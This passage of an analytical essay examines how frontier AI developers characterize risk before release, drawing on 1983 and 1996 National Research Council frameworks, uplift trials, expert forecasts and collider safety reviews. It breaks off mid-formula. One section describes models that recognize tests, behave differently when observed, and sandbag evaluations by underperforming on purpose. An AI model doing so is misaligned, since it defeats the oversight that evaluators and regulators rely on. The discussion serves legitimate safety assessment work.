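# Pre-deployment risk characterization of frontier AI models: who assesses, and how analysis and deliberation combine

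## What risk characterization means, and what it involves for an AI model

Pre-deployment risk characterization means stating, before a developer releases an AI model, what harm the model could do, how likely that harm is, and how reliable those judgments are. It matters most for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer with a finished model has test results, safeguards of uncertain strength and a commercial reason to release it. Someone has to turn the test results and what is known about the safeguards into an account that a company's leadership, a regulator or a concerned outsider can use.

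A risk characterization is often awkward to write because it has to describe both the model and the state of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 independent experts helped to guide, gives an example from 2025. Several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies added safeguards and released the models anyway. That test result reflects the state of the evidence as much as it reflects the models themselves.

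### The definition and its neighbours

The standard definition of risk characterization comes from *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 study of how agencies describe dangers to health, safety and the environment. It was written by a committee of the US National Research Council (NRC), the operating arm of the National Academies. The opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, defines the term as "a synthesis and summary of information about a potentially hazardous situation", made to address the needs and interests of decision makers and of interested and affected parties. According to the study's *Glossary*, affected parties include people who stand to gain or lose without knowing it, and interested parties are people who decide to get informed and involved.

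The definition also ties characterization to an "analytic-deliberative process". The committee uses "analysis" to mean answering factual questions with rigorous, replicable methods that experts have developed. Analysis can be qualitative and can draw on law or social science as well as toxicology. Deliberation is any process in which people raise issues, consider them together and try to persuade one another, such as a public hearing or an argument between two specialists about what a result means. The committee wanted analysis and deliberation to shape each other throughout.

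Suppose a model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus. Hazard identification, which is separate from characterization, establishes that the model could contribute to harm of that kind. The AI industry's main tool for this is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of developers' rules by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model that year. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

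To determine the risk behind a high score on such tests, an assessor has to identify what people might lose and judge how likely the loss is. The likelihood depends on who will have access to the model, whether they could get the same help elsewhere, and whether they would fail at some later step anyway. Risk characterization combines these judgments, including their uncertainties, for the people who must decide what to do. Deciding whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access, or spend more on protection is risk management.

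Risk communication is harder to separate from risk characterization. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried in a 1995 policy statement, which reserved "risk communication" for exchanges with the public and "risk characterization" for what assessors give to managers. The 1996 committee did not adopt this distinction, pointing out that summaries an agency writes for its own staff tend to reach other readers and often improve when outsiders have input.

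### The 1983 model and why a later committee rejected it

The EPA's usage came from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), widely known as the Red Book, in which an earlier NRC committee divided the assessment of toxic chemicals into four steps. Hazard identification determines whether a chemical causes a given illness. Dose-response assessment determines how the chance of illness rises with the dose, and exposure assessment estimates how much of the chemical people encounter. Risk characterization combines the dose-response and exposure findings into an estimate of how much illness to expect, along with the uncertainties from the earlier steps. The committee wrote that this last step "involves no additional scientific knowledge or concepts". Managers then weigh the estimate against costs, engineering and politics.

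The 1983 committee recognized that scientific assessment requires judgment, for example in estimating risks at low doses. The largest animal study then on record used 24,000 animals and was designed only to measure the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 percent. Regulators often cared about far smaller risks, down to 1 in 100,000. Several mathematical curves fitted the animal data about equally well but diverged, sometimes widely, at those lower risks, so assessors had to choose one partly on other grounds. The committee counted 25 such choices in hazard identification alone. It asked agencies to keep assessment and management distinct, but advised against isolating assessors from managers.

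Those cautions influenced practice less than the view of characterization as a final summary. The EPA still endorsed that view in 1995, but the 1996 committee called it "seriously deficient" and proposed a different one.

| | 1983 model | 1996 model |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the process | The last step of risk assessment | A goal that shapes the work from the start |
| Who takes part | Experts in risk analysis | Experts, public officials, and interested and affected parties, as the case requires |
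| What goes in | Finished exposure and dose-response findings | Whatever the decision turns on, which may include fairness, cost and consent |
| Method | Expert judgement and statistics | The same, together with deliberation |
| Main reader | The risk manager | Everyone with a part in the decision |

The change rested on a distinction between getting the science right, which means doing sound work, and getting the right science, which means addressing the questions on which the decision depends. A summary can pass every technical test and still fail to address those questions.

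The committee's leading example was dioxin, whose health risks the EPA finished reassessing in 1994 at a cost of $6 million. The 96-page characterization drew on a 2,000-page document and an estimated $1 billion worth of research, but it did not settle the dispute over how dose relates to cancer. The committee questioned how much a better answer would have helped officials decide where to put waste incinerators or how to clean up contaminated land, since those decisions involve many other chemicals and many harms besides cancer. A neighbourhood that already has several toxic sites may care more about the unfairness of getting another.

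The government spent billions of dollars studying the risk of leaks at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for storing high-level nuclear waste. Many specialists came to think the site potentially acceptable, but most Nevadans remained unconvinced. The studies assumed the country needed a permanent repository soon. Nobody had made a convincing case for that, since the nuclear regulator considered surface storage safe well into the next century.

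A third case, from East Liverpool, Ohio, most resembles an AI developer's situation. Test burns at a hazardous waste incinerator there were meant to reduce uncertainty about its risks, but they intensified the controversy. Some opponents feared that if the definitive analysis waited for the test burns, the owners would have invested so much that the government could not refuse the plant, whatever the results. More precise emissions data would not have addressed this concern, which was about the timing of the analysis. Similarly, a developer that waits until a model is finished to test it for danger has already paid for its training.

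These cases illustrate the idea but do not test it, since the committee picked them. The failure of a narrow characterization in a bitter dispute is also weak evidence that a broader one would have settled anything. The committee's historical argument is perhaps stronger. Before the 1970s, Congress did much of the work of framing federal risk decisions. It formulated the problem and named the outcomes that would trigger regulation, which left agencies to find facts such as whether a chemical causes cancer. Later, agencies increasingly received loosely defined problems and had to work out the questions themselves. A closing summary suits the first situation far better than the second, and AI developers are mostly in the second because they still choose many of their own questions.

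### The seven principles

The committee condensed its advice into seven principles, which the National Research Council's *Principles for Risk Characterization*, the study's last chapter, sets out at length. In brief:

1. Risk characterization should serve a decision, by informing choices and helping to solve problems.
2. Coping with a risk takes a broad understanding of the losses and harms that matter to the interested and affected parties.
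3. A characterization succeeds only if sound analysis, with uncertainties that readers can understand, goes together with deliberation among suitably diverse participants.
4. Those responsible should begin with a provisional diagnosis of the decision, so that they can match the effort and the range of participants to it.
5. They should settle early and explicitly what the problem is, with the affected parties represented.
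6. Analysis and deliberation should inform each other repeatedly, and either may reopen earlier conclusions.
7. Every organization that makes risk decisions should build the staff, skills and habits of review that the other principles demand.

To the objection that this process is slow and expensive, the committee replied that extensive efforts are only occasionally warranted. It said a standard procedure will do for many routine approvals, provided the parties had a say in its design and someone reviews it from time to time. It expected standard procedures to fall short for novel or highly controversial risks. It also believed, reasonably but without giving figures, that its approach could save as much time and money as it takes, by avoiding the delays that follow when an agency misjudges a dispute.

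Frontier AI does not fit neatly into either category. Developers release models often enough to want a routine, yet each new model may have abilities that the routine was not designed for. The framework is also difficult to borrow because the committee often wrote as if the responsible organization were a government agency, although it meant its principles to cover industry too. A government agency has public duties that a company selling the product does not.

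### The terms of a frontier release

Much of the AI vocabulary fits the older scheme. A developer starts with its safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding how to respond. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine used capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer says it must strengthen its protections or stop. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry applies when a model can give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. Its "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

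The developer then runs evaluations and compares the results with the thresholds. These evaluations include the capability tests described above and may also examine how a model tends to behave. If the testers don't try hard enough to draw out what a model can do, a model that has crossed a threshold can appear to fall below it. METR found commitments to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

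Capability thresholds don't measure how much harm to expect. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, depends on the help a model can give, regardless of whether ten people or ten thousand would misuse that help. A risk threshold is a stated limit on how much expected harm is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found that safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, whereas aviation and nuclear power use them.

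Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a model's capabilities from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor for signs of misuse, and protect the model's weights (its numerical parameters) from theft. All of these can fail, and users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before safeguards are applied and, afterwards, either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because a safety case argues for a set conclusion, while an analysis of residual risk may find the risk acceptable or not, readers of a safety case have to look harder for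 what it omits.

The four steps of 1983 have rough counterparts for AI models. Capability evaluation corresponds to hazard identification, and questions about who gets access, and through which safeguards, correspond to exposure assessment. Dose-response assessment is harder to match. The closest equivalent to a dose is "uplift", the extra help a model gives to a person of a certain skill, but assessors have no agreed curve relating uplift to casualties.

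Developers also distinguish between internal and external deployment. In internal deployment, a developer uses a model in its own work, often before any public release. In external deployment, it makes the model available to customers or the public, either widely or to a selected group. The distinction affects when a risk characterization is due. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a "High" model before deployment, but for a "Critical" model it requires them during development, regardless of release plans. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and the risks found.

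Choosing what to test is also a matter of getting the right science. METR found that the threats most often covered across the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Bengio and colleagues note that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less emphasis. A developer can defend the narrower list by arguing that it covers the gravest dangers at the frontier of capability. The National Research Council committee rejected that kind of defence in 1996 because it held that no prior definition of risk can settle which outcomes are relevant to a decision. That position is hard to apply in full to a general-purpose model, whose possible uses are open-ended, but it does at least put the burden on developers to explain what they leave out. The committee also warned that readers may assume an outcome carries no risk if a characterization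 never mentions it.

In late 2026, developers write most of these documents themselves. They publish safety frameworks and system cards, and Anthropic also issues a periodic Risk Report on its models and the safeguards against their risks. Outside evaluators such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute contribute findings on some models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The executives who decide on release read the documents first, followed by regulators, business customers, safety researchers and journalists, most of whom see only what the developer publishes. Bengio and colleagues report that even policymakers have limited access to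 information about how developers test for emerging risks and how well different protective measures work.

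## Assessing a harm that has not yet happened

Much of what developers write about a model before release concerns harms that nobody has yet seen. An insurer can estimate the rate of house fires from decades of records and check that estimate against each new year of claims. Assessors of frontier AI have no such record for epidemics started with a model's help. They have the beginnings of one for cyberattacks, where Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools.

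A few years without a catastrophe would be too short a record to show that the annual risk is low. Suppose people had used models of a given ability for three years without a catastrophe, and the chance of one is the same every year. At the usual 95 percent confidence, those three years would rule out only annual probabilities above about 63 percent. Ruling out anything above 0.3 percent, roughly what biosecurity experts have guessed for a large human-caused epidemic, would take about a thousand years without a catastrophe.

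### The evidence chain

With no record of past harm to draw on, assessors estimate the risk in steps. They describe how the harm could come about, test whether the model has the relevant ability, estimate how much more a person could do with the model than without it, allow for safeguards, and work out how bad the result would be. Each step involves both measurement and judgement.

| Link | What assessors can measure | What they have to judge |
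|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Past attacks and failed attempts | Which actors and routes to consider, and which to leave out |
| Capability test | The model's score on questions or tasks | Whether testers drew out its full ability, and whether the tasks resemble the real ones |
| Uplift | The gap in success between people with the model and people without it | Whether the volunteers resemble the people in the scenario |
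| Safeguards | How often testers get past refusals and filters | How hard, and for how long, real attackers would try |
| Size of harm | Deaths and costs in past events | How far a new event would spread, and how well society would respond |

The scenario comes first because it determines what the testers should measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A gang with moderate resources attacks small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI tools help the gang collect email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing messages. Each step takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent, more of them succeed, and businesses lose more money. In one method the paper describes, assessors split a scenario like this into steps, estimate how each would go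 without AI, use test scores as a stand-in for how AI changes the odds, and combine the steps statistically. The method's developers have applied it to nine cyber scenarios.

Biological risk is harder to assess because attacks are rarer and experiments are slower. The 2024 review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argued that a confident assessment needs both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. It judged the research of the time to be at an early stage and often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency.

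Of the links between a model and a harm, capability is the cheapest to measure, which may be why developers rely so heavily on capability tests. These tests can underrate a model if testers give it less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Multiple-choice questions can overrate it, because models sometimes reach the right answer through shortcuts. Even an accurate score is only one input to a risk estimate, and Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to incorporate test results into a wider model of the risk.

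*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, follows the chain all the way to a numerical estimate. It uses historical cases, expert judgement and reference-class forecasting (estimating from how often similar things have happened). If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a separate study of operational risk also gave significant results, the report concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. It equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

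Dividing the deaths by the probability gives the estimate's assumed average toll, about two million per epidemic. A laboratory trial could in principle measure the 10-point rise, but not the toll or the number of undergraduates who would want to carry out an attack. The report states high uncertainty throughout. Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed it arrived at similar median ranges, which is some reassurance, although they had no accident record to consult either.

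### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate built this way holds only if the argument behind it does. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a million has estimated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that its own argument is sound. The people who must live with the decision care about P(X), which is:

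P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the report's figure is one in a million, the chance that its argument has a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is one in a hundred.

- Sound argument: 0.999 × 1 in a million, or about 1 in a million.
- Flawed argument: 0.001 × 1 in a hundred, or 10 in a million.

The total is about 11 in a million, and ten of those eleven come from the chance that the argument is wrong. When the reported risk is this small, checking the argument is therefore much more useful than refining the calculation. If the assessors refine their calculation until the reported risk is ten times smaller, the total only falls to about 10 in a million. If they halve the chance of a flaw instead, it falls to about 6 in a million.

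Ord and colleagues thought one in a thousand was, if anything, an optimistic estimate of the rate of serious error in careful work. They cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, in which between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is presumably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

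They also divide the ways to fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed on theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. If calculation errors occur independently of the rest, the chance that the whole argument is sound is the product of three terms:

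P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

For an AI release, the threat scenarios correspond roughly to the theory, the tests that stand in for real misuse to the model, and the scoring to the calculation. Suppose, again for illustration, that an assessor is 95 percent sure of the scenarios, 80 percent sure that the tests represent them, and 99 percent sure of the scoring. The argument then has about a 75 percent chance of being sound. If a flawed argument means a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe, as before, the total risk is about 2,500 in a million, however small the report's own estimate is.

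The weak point is P(X|not A). Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if an argument fails in some unspecified way, and the number chosen largely determines the answer. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, so they ask how small it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable, and then whether anyone has an argument that it is that small. I find this more useful than the headline formula alone because it replaces a guess with a question that a reviewer can put to a developer.

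Doubt about an argument raises the overall risk estimate when the reported figure is close to zero, because almost any other value is higher. For a mid-range figure, doubt could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. One objection is that every safety argument seems hopeless because some chance of error always remains. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces that chance, because both would have to fail. Independence is hard to achieve for AI, where several tests of the same model can share one mistaken assumption.

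### The collider reviews

In 1999 and 2000, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists had to assess the risk of a catastrophe without precedent. Some people feared that the collider could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Two groups, Busza and colleagues for Brookhaven and Dar and colleagues for the European laboratory CERN, reviewed the danger and found the experiment safe. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent examined their arguments in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003).

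Both groups gave theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist. They also drew on a natural experiment, since cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years in collisions somewhat like the collider's without destroying it. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to derive three upper limits on the risk over ten years of operation, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. The two more cautious limits were about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the first version of their paper described these as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues worked from the observed rate of supernovae and put their main limit at 1 in 50 million.

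Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the maximum number of expected deaths. This was 120 for the limit from Dar and colleagues and 60,000 for the most cautious limit from Busza and colleagues, even after they had refined it by a factor of ten. The leader of the CERN panel called this multiplication "absurd". Kent answered that nobody would have authorized a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and that on standard principles of risk analysis a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the equivalent number of certain deaths.

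Kent objected that the reviewers had offered upper bounds on the risk as sufficient reassurance by themselves. Anyone who relies on an upper bound alone has to be willing to accept a risk that high. His critique does not show that the collider was dangerous, and he wrote that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. After his criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring language, declined to say what bound would be acceptable, and based their case on theory. As Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiment partly based on the first version of their review, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

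The laboratories had chosen the reviewers, and Kent thought outsiders could reasonably read such reviews as public relations for a conclusion already reached. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits in advance, and to start the research well before the experiment, with experts who had no stake in it.

Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a further flaw in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion stood, but the experts had missed the flaw in the published argument for it. Ord and colleagues also counted around 30 steps in the analysis by Dar and colleagues. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would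 be 0.3 percent, vastly more than the risk the analysis reported.

Giddings and Mangano improved on earlier reviews in one respect when they assessed black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider in 2008. They offered three arguments in sequence, each of which would matter only if the one before it failed. But reviewers were still tempted to quote tiny probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of such a figure being wrong is much larger than the figure itself.

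AI developers are in a weaker position than the physicists were because they have neither a well-tested theory of what a trained model will do nor evidence from billions of years of similar events in nature.

### A trial with novices

They can at least run their own experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the uplift link directly. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The people assessing their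 work did not know who had used AI.

The team's preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the ends of that interval, the models would have cut completion by three quarters or raised it from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent.

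The interval is wide because so few people finished. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In a post hoc analysis, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect on ordinary novices using mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence against a doubling.

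Estimating risk from this result still requires judgement. The participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. A determined attacker might get more out of the models, and better ones have appeared since. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

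### Asking experts for probabilities

When assessors cannot measure a risk, they can ask experts to estimate probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The researchers asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities.

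The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. The median rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25 percent in another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. It dropped back to 0.4 percent if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

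Most of the experts expected the troubleshooting result after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already achieved it by April 2025. The experts had misjudged a fact about AI that could be checked within months, so their judgement of less checkable facts may be no better. They also associated this ability with a fivefold rise in risk, yet novices in the trial, who had access to o3 among other models, did not complete the core tasks detectably more often than the control group. That result is in tension with the forecast, though the experts may have had more skilled attackers in mind and the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

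In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's outcome before it was known. The median guess was that 12 percent of participants would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, although the groups were small.

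Sixty-five of them answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and 30 of them did not change their answer. That may be reasonable, since the trial bears on one step in the chain of events and human-caused outbreaks include laboratory accidents that need no AI. Still, the best available experiment did very little to settle the final estimate. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold spread. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, when respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, as they would in a Delphi panel. That convergence could reflect learning or deference, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

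### Clean results, and models that recognize tests

A clean test result is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the test would probably have detected that ability. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor initially sees a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects the ability in 90 percent of the models that have it, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the test detects it in only 20 percent of them, a clean result lowers the chance to only about 17 percent. The two results would look identical in a system card unless the developer also reported the test's sensitivity.

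Bengio and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They note that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, since teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. The results also depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get, and which tools the model can use.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes the sensitivity of a test much harder to know. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. Experiments have also produced "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than it does elsewhere. An inspector can learn a fire alarm's failure rate from repeated trials because the alarm behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. But if a model recognizes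 a test, repeating the test may simply repeat the error, so a hundred clean results could be little more informative than one.

Evaluation awareness does most damage to conclusions about how a model tends to behave, because a model that behaves well only under observation would pass the test. A high score on a test of ability is harder to explain away, since a model can hide a skill but can't easily fake one. Evaluation awareness therefore mostly undermines reassuring results. The evidence for it comes largely from experiments, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to real deployment. But a developer that relies on a reassuring result still has to give some reason to think that its model didn't behave differently because it was being tested.

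### Whether to put numbers on it

Because these estimates involve so much guesswork, some people would rather describe risks in words. An example from the history of atomic weapons supports their view. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent checked the scientific analysis and found neither that figure nor any basis for deriving one. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up.

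Ziosi and colleagues give more general reasons for caution about numerical estimates. A single score can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than it is, especially when officials use it to compare very different risks. Discrimination and human rights violations are hard to quantify, and there is no relevant history for estimating the risk of losing control over an AI system. A risk may also consist of many interacting scenarios, which a single number would obscure. The European Union's Code of Practice accepts qualitative ratings such as "moderate" as well as probabilities.

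Numerical estimates are useful because they expose mistakes. Kent could show that "a comfortable margin of error" allowed for thousands of expected deaths only because the physicists had attached a probability to the phrase. Numbers also help people decide where to focus their effort, as when the expert panel judged that two safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Comparing a risk with a stated limit also requires both to be on the same scale.

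On balance, probability estimates seem useful for harms that assessors can break into steps, provided they publish the steps, the spread of opinion and their estimate of the chance that their argument is wrong. For a harm like loss of control, where even the steps are in dispute, a probability may do little more than make the assessment look authoritative. Forecasts of measurable quantities are the easiest to defend because people can check them against what happens. For example, after seeing the trial's results, the panel in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent with 2030 models.

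## How analysis and deliberation combine, step by step

Kent's criticism of the Brookhaven review apparently came too late to affect the government's approval. The 1996 committee wanted such arguments to start much earlier. *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, a chapter of its National Academies study, argues that people learn about a risk through deliberation as well as analysis. Both can contribute to each of five steps: formulating the problem, designing the process, choosing which options and outcomes to study, gathering and interpreting information, and synthesizing the results. The chapter rejects the common view that experts analyse a risk first and other people then discuss what to do about it.

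Much deliberation already happens without being called that. The National Academies' *Deliberation*, another chapter of the study, cites peer review, in which scientists argue over methods and inferences and may weigh the reputation of a colleague who reports a surprising result. Managers also deliberate when they decide which harms to study. So an organization has less choice than it might think about whether to deliberate, and mostly chooses who takes part. The National Research Council held that anyone who wants to keep that group small should have to justify it.

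The committee admitted that the evidence for this is thin. Agencies had rarely reported how their own attempts turned out, so the committee relied on cases and its members' experience. Three of the cases are worth describing in detail because in each one people changed the analysis by arguing about it.

### Problem formulation: the drinking-water negotiation

Analysts are often the first to report a hazard, and they can estimate which remedies are feasible. Discussion brings out other ways to define the problem. For example, a city running out of landfill space may define its problem as too little disposal capacity or as too much waste. Waste haulers usually prefer to work on capacity.

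In 1992 the EPA was preparing a rule on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. Chlorine kills microbes, but it also reacts with organic matter in the water to form compounds, some of which cause cancer. The agency expected to set maximum levels for the by-products, but it saw that changing the treatment could let more microbes through. It also expected a court challenge to any rule it wrote alone, so it convened a negotiating committee of 18 people representing the main interests, supported by a working group of technical specialists. Companies that sold chlorine and treatment equipment wanted seats too. Because they had valuable knowledge but also an obvious stake, a compromise let them join the technical group but not the negotiating committee.

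The National Academies' *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization*, an appendix to the study, recounts what followed. Some members did not accept the trade-off, because protecting the watershed, or filtering the water before disinfecting it, would leave less organic matter for the chlorine to react with. The negotiators asked for evidence, and 23 specialists came to brief them. The technical group drew up 31 treatment scenarios to compare. Most sessions opened with the group's answers to questions from the previous session, and those answers tended to raise more questions. For example, when the negotiators asked what each technology would cost nationally, the analysts replied that they first needed to know the quality of untreated water across the country.

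The new data suggested that watershed protection would help but would not be enough. The negotiators never agreed on one definition of the problem, but they had agreed early on what a good rule should do. Their criteria included protecting health, being affordable and taking account of vulnerable groups, and they judged the proposals against them. They proposed two substantive rules, one limiting the by-products and one aimed at preventing them from forming, an outcome nobody had anticipated. They added a third that required large suppliers to collect the missing data, so that a second round of talks could revise the limits.

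One negotiator, who represented small and mostly rural suppliers, left when the others rejected his proposals. His group appealed directly to Congress, and the Senate wrote easier terms for small suppliers into a 1994 bill, which later failed for unrelated reasons. The committee saw this as a threat to any such process, because a party that can do better elsewhere can leave, making the others feel they have wasted their time.

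### Process design: California's false start

Process design determines who takes part, in what role, and how they will use the analysis. Analysts can trace who is exposed to a hazard to find people who don't yet know they have a stake, and to provide a reasonable check on those who claim one. Analysis can't determine how many seats each group should have or who should speak for future generations, so people have to discuss those questions.

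The California Comparative Risk Project, which set out in the early 1990s to rank the state's environmental problems, began by keeping analysis and deliberation apart. Three technical committees were to rank risks to human health, ecosystems and social welfare. Three other committees would consider management options and the legal and economic constraints on them. The rankings would be combined at a two-day symposium near the end of the project.

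Critics objected almost at once that the technical committees would be making policy choices throughout their work, and that estimates for the whole population would hide how unequally the risks fell. The state's environmental agency redesigned the project. It created an environmental justice committee, brought in critics of conventional risk analysis, and let the technical and non-technical committees exchange work as they went. Equity became one of the criteria for ranking risks to health and welfare.

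Each technical committee then agreed to a surprising extent, given how varied its members were. But trade groups complained to the press and the governor's office that the method "downplays the traditional role of science". The state released the report in an election year without publicizing it or, apparently, using its rankings. The National Academies worried that participants who saw their work set aside would be hard to recruit again.

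The redesign therefore did not reduce controversy, and the case is poor evidence that broader deliberation leads to better policy. It is better evidence against the original design, because the technical committees could not rank risks without deciding whether an unequal distribution made a risk worse. The original design would have brought in the people who cared most about that question only after the ranking.

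### Options and outcomes: a power company looks for a site

Next the participants choose which courses of action to compare and which consequences to study. Analysts can eliminate options that are illegal or physically impossible and roughly estimate how large each consequence might be. Other people can point out consequences that the analysts missed. For example, the committee imagined an agency that was studying radon in household wells and had not considered its effects on farm animals until farmers asked.

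Of the three cases, the Florida Power Corporation's search for a power plant site most resembles a frontier model release, because a company with a commercial stake ran the process. In the late 1980s the company wanted to build a 3,000-megawatt coal-fired plant, and its staff and consultants narrowed a region covering Florida and the southern parts of Georgia and Alabama to 172 candidate areas. Two groups then deliberated separately about what made a good site. One was made up of company managers and staff, and the other was an advisory group of eight prominent people, including an environmental lawyer, academics, and representatives of environmental and business groups.

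The consultants used multiattribute utility analysis, which gives each site a weighted score:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

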